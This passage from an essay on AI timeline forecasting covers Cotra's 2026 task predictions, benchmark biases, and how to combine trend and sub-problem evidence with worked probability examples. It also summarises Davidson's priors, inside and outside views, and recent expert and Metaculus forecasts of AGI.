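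Reliability in unusual conditions is also still hard to achieve. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out. But the cars sometimes requested human confirmation before crossing, and so many requests came in at once that waiting cars blocked streets. As Marcus warns, a system can do well on thousands of ordinary cases and still depend on people for the rare ones.

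### Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

Cotra's 2026 predictions test both kinds of forecast, because they include tasks she expected AI to manage and tasks she expected it to fail. In January she chose two tasks in each of five areas, one she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year and one she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence gives her verdicts as of 13 August.

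| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Verdict | Task with a 20% chance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new strategy game | Not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Very close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, but possible by year's end |
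| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal | Results good enough, writing in doubt |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected, though several of the verdicts are close calls and she relied heavily on two AI models to help her score them. The order of difficulty is clearer, with mathematics well ahead of her forecast and organising only roughly on schedule. The wedding requires months of dealing with suppliers and guests, and she thinks poor reliability and judgement would hurt AI agents badly on a project of that size, even though language models have the knowledge it needs.

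### Why checkable tasks fall first

Cotra also warns that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which she thinks made them disproportionately easy for AI. The same concern applies to most of the evidence for rapid progress. A mathematics problem with a known answer is convenient for both testing and training a model because a computer can mark it. The training program can let a model attempt thousands of such problems and reinforce the methods that lead to correct answers, which isn't possible for a task like planning a wedding, where testing each plan would mean holding a wedding.

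Benchmarks therefore tend to measure the abilities that developers find easiest to improve. Suppose machines succeed at 95% of checkable tasks and 40% of all others. If nine-tenths of a benchmark consists of checkable tasks, its score is:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

If only 40% of real work is checkable, the same machines succeed at 62% of all real work. The benchmark also overstates the speed of progress. If success on checkable tasks had risen from 50% to 95% while success on the rest stayed at 40%, the benchmark score would have risen by 40.5 percentage points and the success rate on real work by 18.

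Test designers add another bias by choosing tasks that current models fail. Scores on a new test therefore start near zero however capable the models are, and a rapid rise partly reflects that choice of tasks. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 rose because models improved, but from a starting point that the designers had deliberately set low.

Critics' lists have the opposite bias. Critics usually stop mentioning a task once machines master it, as they did with chess and the tightrope walker's balance, so each year's list contains only tasks that machines still fail at. Brooks and Cotra avoid this bias by choosing their tasks in advance and reporting on all of them.

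It can also be hard to tell whether a task is difficult or nobody has seriously tried it. Cotra thinks AI agents may already have every skill needed to plan a child's birthday party, but she found no documented case of one doing so from start to finish. Setting up the software and paying for the computing might be more trouble than the party is worth. A company that trains a mathematics model, by contrast, publishes the result within days. A lack of documented success is therefore weaker evidence of inability in everyday work than in mathematics, yet critics most often look to everyday work for the abilities that machines lack.

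## How to combine trend evidence with sub-problem evidence

Suppose a trend in computing points to a human-level machine in 2029, and a study of the abilities machines lack points to 2045. If the machine needs both the computing and the missing abilities, the forecast should be the later date, 2045, rather than the average, 2037.

Averaging the two forecasts gives the wrong date even when they agree. If each forecast gives its condition an even chance of holding by 2035, and the conditions are independent, the chance that both hold by then is only 25%. The chance of a human-level machine therefore doesn't reach 50% until after 2035.

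### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Say there is a 60% chance that the trend condition holds by the end of 2030, meaning that some laboratory can afford enough computing and has enough data. Data could run short, since Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the good human-written public text between 2026 and 2032. Say the machine also needs one breakthrough, perhaps in lasting memory, which has a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 if it hasn't arrived already. The chance of four years without it is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so the chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 is 34%.

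If the two conditions are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.60 × 0.34, or about 20%. If they tend to occur together, the chance is higher, but it can't exceed 34%, because the machine can't arrive without the breakthrough. Averaging the two probabilities gives 47%, which is too high however the conditions are related.

Progress in computing probably makes solving the sub-problems somewhat more likely, because cheap computing lets researchers run more experiments and AI systems may help with the research. But Sarma and colleagues describe a sceptical view that present systems can't make the conceptual leaps needed to produce their own replacements. On that view, more computing does little to speed up the breakthrough, and the estimate stays near 21%.

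All this assumes that the breakthrough is necessary. Larger versions of today's systems, with ordinary improvements, might acquire the missing ability without one. Call the probability of this s. If s is independent of the trend condition, the chance of a human-level machine by the end of 2030 is:

s × 60% + (1 − s) × 21%

Two people who agree on everything in the example except s can end up 31 points apart, since putting s at 10% gives 25% and putting it at 90% gives 56%. Doubling the breakthrough rate to 20% a year makes less difference, raising the independent case by 14 points, from 21% to 35%.

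Kurzweil's defenders and critics mostly disagree about whether scaling suffices, which Sarma and colleagues call "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". By their account, people who think it does expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think a few targeted innovations are also necessary expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning has fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later.

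The disagreement matters much less for distant dates, because at 10% a year the breakthrough has a 92% chance of arriving by the end of 2050. A breakthrough could also make the trend condition unnecessary by reducing the computing power a machine needs, as Yudkowsky expected. In that case the chance by 2030 is 34%, the same as the chance of the breakthrough alone.

### Estimating how often breakthroughs come

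A forecaster needs some basis for a figure like 10% a year. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimates such rates from how long people have already been trying and how long comparable work has taken, deliberately ignoring how close the field seems to success.

The starting point is a problem posed by the mathematician Laplace. How likely is the sun to rise tomorrow, if all we know about it is that it has risen on each of N days? Laplace's answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2). The same rule applies to failures, so after n years without success, the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failed years of AI research since 1956, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% for the sixteen years to 2036.

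Davidson rejects this because the same rule would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. He replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability, 1/N, which represents how hard the problem looked before anyone tried. In his preferred version, after n failed years:

chance of success next year = 1/(N + n)

chance of success within m more years = m/(N + n + m − 1)

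In this version, half of all comparable projects succeed within N − 1 years, so N can be estimated from past projects. Davidson found eleven cases in which a scientific field achieved an ambitious goal, after a median of 75 years. Since that list leaves out failures, he chose 1/300 for AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. The formula then gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The estimate is higher if trials are measured in researchers' time or computing instead of years, because both were growing fast. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

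The method also applies to a single breakthrough. As another invented example, suppose researchers solved half of all comparable machine-learning problems within nine years, so that N is 10, and that serious work on lasting memory in language models began in 2020. By the end of 2026, seven years have passed without success. The chance of success in 2027 is then 1/17, about 6%, and the chance by the end of 2030 is 4/20, or 20%. That is well below the 34% in the first example, because seven years without success are evidence that the problem is hard.

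The result depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If serious work on the problem goes back to 1990, there have been 37 years without success, and the chance by 2030 drops to 8%. If research is growing fast enough that the next four years will contain as much effort as the last seven, those four years count as seven trials, and the chance rises to 30%. Choosing a start date requires judging whether we can learn much about forgetting in large networks from decades of work on small ones.

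Davidson also tests what happens if AGI needs several independent achievements. If the chance of success in the first hundred years stays the same, splitting AGI into two achievements raises his 4.2% estimate for 2036 to 5.4%, and splitting it into a hundred raises it to 6.9%. Needing many parts makes success in the early years very unlikely, which shifts probability to later years, and after six decades nobody using this method knows how many parts remain. So a critic who argues for a late date because intelligence has many parts also has to show that several of them are still missing.

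The method's major weakness is that it ignores how close current systems are to AGI, which is the evidence most people care about. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his estimates for the next few years too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. Now it probably makes them too low. With his value of 1/300 and no success through 2026, the formula gives less than 1% for 2027 to 2029, and it would give the same result if language models had never been built.

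### Inside and outside views

Davidson's approach belongs to a tradition that began with the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), they argued that people treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of past cases. Forecasting from the plan at hand, called the inside view, tends to be over-optimistic. The outside view starts from how similar projects turned out.

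Kahneman tells the story behind the idea in McKinsey Quarterly. His team was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in about two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. He calls the close match a fluke, and says we should expect the outside view to show only roughly where the answer lies, and only if the reference class (the set of similar cases) is well chosen.

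He also explains how to combine the two views. Someone guessing a woman's height should start from the average for women in her city, then adjust upwards on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. Likewise, a forecaster can start with a base rate like Davidson's, then adjust it for what present systems can and can't do.

A forecast based on a list of missing abilities takes an inside view, and its date could be too early or too late. Planners are over-optimistic partly because they leave out problems they haven't foreseen, and a critic's list will leave some out too, which would make the date too early. But critics aren't planning to build the machine, so they may not be as optimistic as planners, and they may also overlook shortcuts that would bring the date forward.

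Experiments on breaking judgements into parts have had mixed results. *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) compared direct estimates of quantities with estimates made by multiplying parts. Multiplying helped when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but otherwise often made the estimates worse. *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (Kruger and Evans, 2004) found that people who listed a task's components gave longer and less over-optimistic time estimates. This favours listing sub-problems, but people already knew how to do those tasks. Neither study shows that people can judge how long an unsolved scientific problem will take.

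The outside view is also hard to apply, because AI belongs to many reference classes. In 2008 Hanson compared the arrival of machine intelligence with the arrivals of farming and industry, each of which greatly sped up economic growth, and argued that a third such jump would fit the pattern. Yudkowsky replied in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* that the outside view works for cases with the same underlying causes, such as one student's successive essays, but not for a few great transitions with different causes. Hanson's survey of AI specialists used another class, the past progress of AI subfields, and suggested a wait of a century or more.

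Kokotajlo objected to the term "outside view" in a 2021 essay, *Taboo "Outside View"*. People had come to use it for trend extrapolation, loose analogy and deference to experts, as well as for statistics on similar cases. He argued that people then wrongly treated the evidence for using such statistics as support for the other methods. He recommended naming the particular method instead.

Kurzweil extrapolated one curve without checking how often such curves had held for other technologies, so his forecast only resembles what Kahneman meant by an outside view. Farmer and Lafond checked 53 technologies, and their error bands are much closer to it.

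Yudkowsky is right that no reference class fits AI well, but a forecaster can still see how much the choice of class affects the estimate. For AGI by 2036, Davidson's most optimistic reading of the record of scientific fields gives a probability of 12%, and his lowest plausible reading gives 0.5%. Mathematical conjectures, which he considers least informative about AGI, give about 6%. These estimates differ widely, but all are low, so anyone who expects AGI by 2029 needs strong evidence from AI systems themselves.

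### Finding out what people disagree about

Two people can give the same date for different reasons, or different dates because of a single fact. Conditional questions help to separate these cases by asking what someone would believe if a particular event happened. Here are two invented forecasters:

| | Chance of a memory breakthrough by the end of 2028 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 if it comes | The same if it doesn't | Overall chance of AGI by the end of 2030 |
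|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Sceptic | 14% | 40% | 5% | 10% |

Each forecaster's overall figure has to equal the weighted average of their conditional ones. This is worth checking because people's separate answers are often inconsistent. The two forecasters are 40 points apart now. They will be 30 points apart if the breakthrough comes and 25 if it doesn't, so most of their disagreement is about something other than memory. A question whose answer would shrink the gap to five points either way would be far more useful.

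The Forecasting Research Institute asked questions like these in a small pilot for METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). It asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) how much AI progress would speed up under several hypothetical conditions.

Discussion alone has done little to reduce disagreement about AI. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts deliberated in four stages over four months. Sarma and colleagues report that the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI at the end.

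An adversarial collaboration goes further because the opponents agree in advance on which evidence should change their minds. The institute ran one in 2023 with 22 people, half of them worried about catastrophe from AI and half sceptical, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The two groups finished nearly as far apart as they began. The 2022 tournament also asked when AGI would arrive, but the lasting disagreement in both projects was about the dangers of AI. Opponents may make more progress on dates, which depend less on how societies would respond, but the 2023 result is a reason not to expect much from a well-chosen question.

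Sarma and colleagues make eight recommendations, several of which would help combine trend evidence with sub-problem evidence. They recommend building forecasts around conditional questions and having researchers from other disciplines develop competing models. They also recommend forecasting tournaments on milestones six to twenty-four months away, so that forecasters build a track record before anyone has to rely on their AGI forecasts.

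There is already a little evidence on who would forecast AI progress well. From 2021 to 2023 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores. According to Sarma and colleagues' summary of his account, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition maths problems. The AI experts improved in the second year, while the superforecasters kept guessing too low. General forecasting skill apparently didn't make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, at least over two years when progress was unusually fast.

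Sarma and colleagues also recommend tracking leading indicators, measurements that should change before AGI arrives. Their advice on how to use them isn't quite consistent. They suggest concrete triggers for reconsidering forecasts of later dates, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating over half of AI research, but they also warn against "trip wires" because machines have passed many remarkable thresholds without any dramatic change in policy. (They disclose that language models drafted most of the text and that people checked and revised it.) For forecasting, at least, it makes sense to write the thresholds down in advance.

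### How far current estimates differ

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most recent large set of expert answers, collected in April and May 2026. The table lists them beside other forecasts, which have different targets. The crowd estimates come from Metaculus' list of questions as of 26 July 2026.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Forecast |
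|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100 and, if so, a median of 2050 |
| The institute's superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100 and, if so, a median of 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
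| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system", which must also pass a robotics test | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Khoja, 2025 | A public model scores above 95% on the ten-ability scale | 50% by the end of 2028 |

The experts' 2050 is easy to misread. It assumes that AGI arrives this century, to which the median expert gives 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. They also put a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier under the same assumption, which implies 60% overall. An even chance therefore comes in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because multiplying the median answers to two questions isn't the same as asking one.)

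The institute's definition of AGI explains some of the gap between its panel's forecast and Metaculus's. The system must beat a top-tenth professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the human cost. AGI therefore arrives only when the last occupation meets this standard, so its date is the latest of hundreds rather than the later of two. Most of the panel must then agree that it has happened. A footnote in the institute's post instead describes a system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That target is harder because the system must beat the best humans, but easier because it doesn't have to succeed in every occupation. Sarma and colleagues likewise define "high-level machine intelligence" in two ways, once as beating humans at every task and once as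 doing most professions as well as a typical person.

But experts' forecasts also differ from the trend when the definition is fixed. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. METR's measure of this was an hour and a half when the survey opened, so reaching eight hours required 2.4 more doublings. At METR's original pace of seven months per doubling, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. The experts must have expected the trend to slow sharply.

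The experts also forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was close to the year-end forecast with more than seven months left, so the experts may have underestimated progress in 2026. But one model doesn't establish a faster trend, and progress has been quickest on software tasks.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the range would still be wide if the panel settled all its disputes. Quoting only the median hides both kinds of uncertainty.

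Another reason for caution is that forecasters have tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked, according to an analysis of 95 past predictions cited by Sarma and colleagues. The dates from the 2023 survey (2047) and the 2026 panel (2050), both 24 years away, fit this pattern. This could be a coincidence, since the questions differ and a 2022 survey gave a date 38 years away. Still, people have been predicting AGI in 15 to 25 years for decades without much evidence.

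AI companies and groups like the AI Futures Project, whose members expect full automation of coding around 2028, forecast much earlier dates than the panel does. Murphy and colleagues note that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of lab leaders' warnings. Apart from differences in definition, the gap comes largely from disagreement about whether scaling suffices (s in the worked example) and whether AI systems will speed up AI research enough to supply whatever scaling doesn't, which would raise the breakthrough rate. Company leaders know more about unreleased systems than outsiders do, but they also have a financial interest in early dates.

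### What would favour one side from 2027 to 2029

An observation favours whichever side gave it the higher probability beforehand. For example, a lasting-memory breakthrough by the end of 2028 has a 19% chance at the invented rate of 10% a year, while Khoja's forecast needed a chance of about 68%, on the rough calculation made earlier. The breakthrough is therefore 3.6 times as likely on the faster view, and someone who began at even odds should move to 78% for that view if it comes. Its absence is 2.5 times as likely on the slower view, and the same person should then move to 72% for the slower view, so either result would shift the odds without settling the question.

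Some results, such as an early success for LeCun's world models, would show that a critic was right without supporting a late date. The Turing-test wager will provide little evidence either way, since many people who doubt that AGI is near could also expect a machine to win it.

Sarma and colleagues look to training runs costing $10 billion or more for evidence on scaling. They estimate that the largest runs in early 2026 cost up to $1 billion. If costs grow 2.5-fold a year, the first $10 billion run would come in the second half of 2028.

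| By | What to check | Favours an early date | Favours a later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | METR's 80% time horizon, which would pass eight hours by about March 2027 at seven months per doubling | It is well past eight hours | It is still below eight hours |
| End of 2028 | Long-term memory storage, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero | A released model earns more than half marks, and still does when tested again weeks later | The best score is still near zero |
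| End of 2028 | The first training runs costing $10 billion | Large gains on unfamiliar kinds of problem that nobody trained the model for | Gains mainly on problems like those in training |
| End of 2028 | AI's contribution to AI research | AI does most of the research, and algorithms improve much faster than threefold a year | AI does most of the research, but algorithms improve no faster than before |
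| Mid-2029 | Six months in one office job | An AI system improves with experience about as much as a new employee | People still have to rewrite its instructions to correct repeated mistakes |
| Late 2029 | Time horizons after growth in computing slows, if it does | They keep doubling at the old pace | They slow roughly in proportion |
| End of 2029 | An open search for cognitive tasks that educated adults can do and no machine can | Critics find none that survive checking | Critics find several, including ones they named in 2026 |
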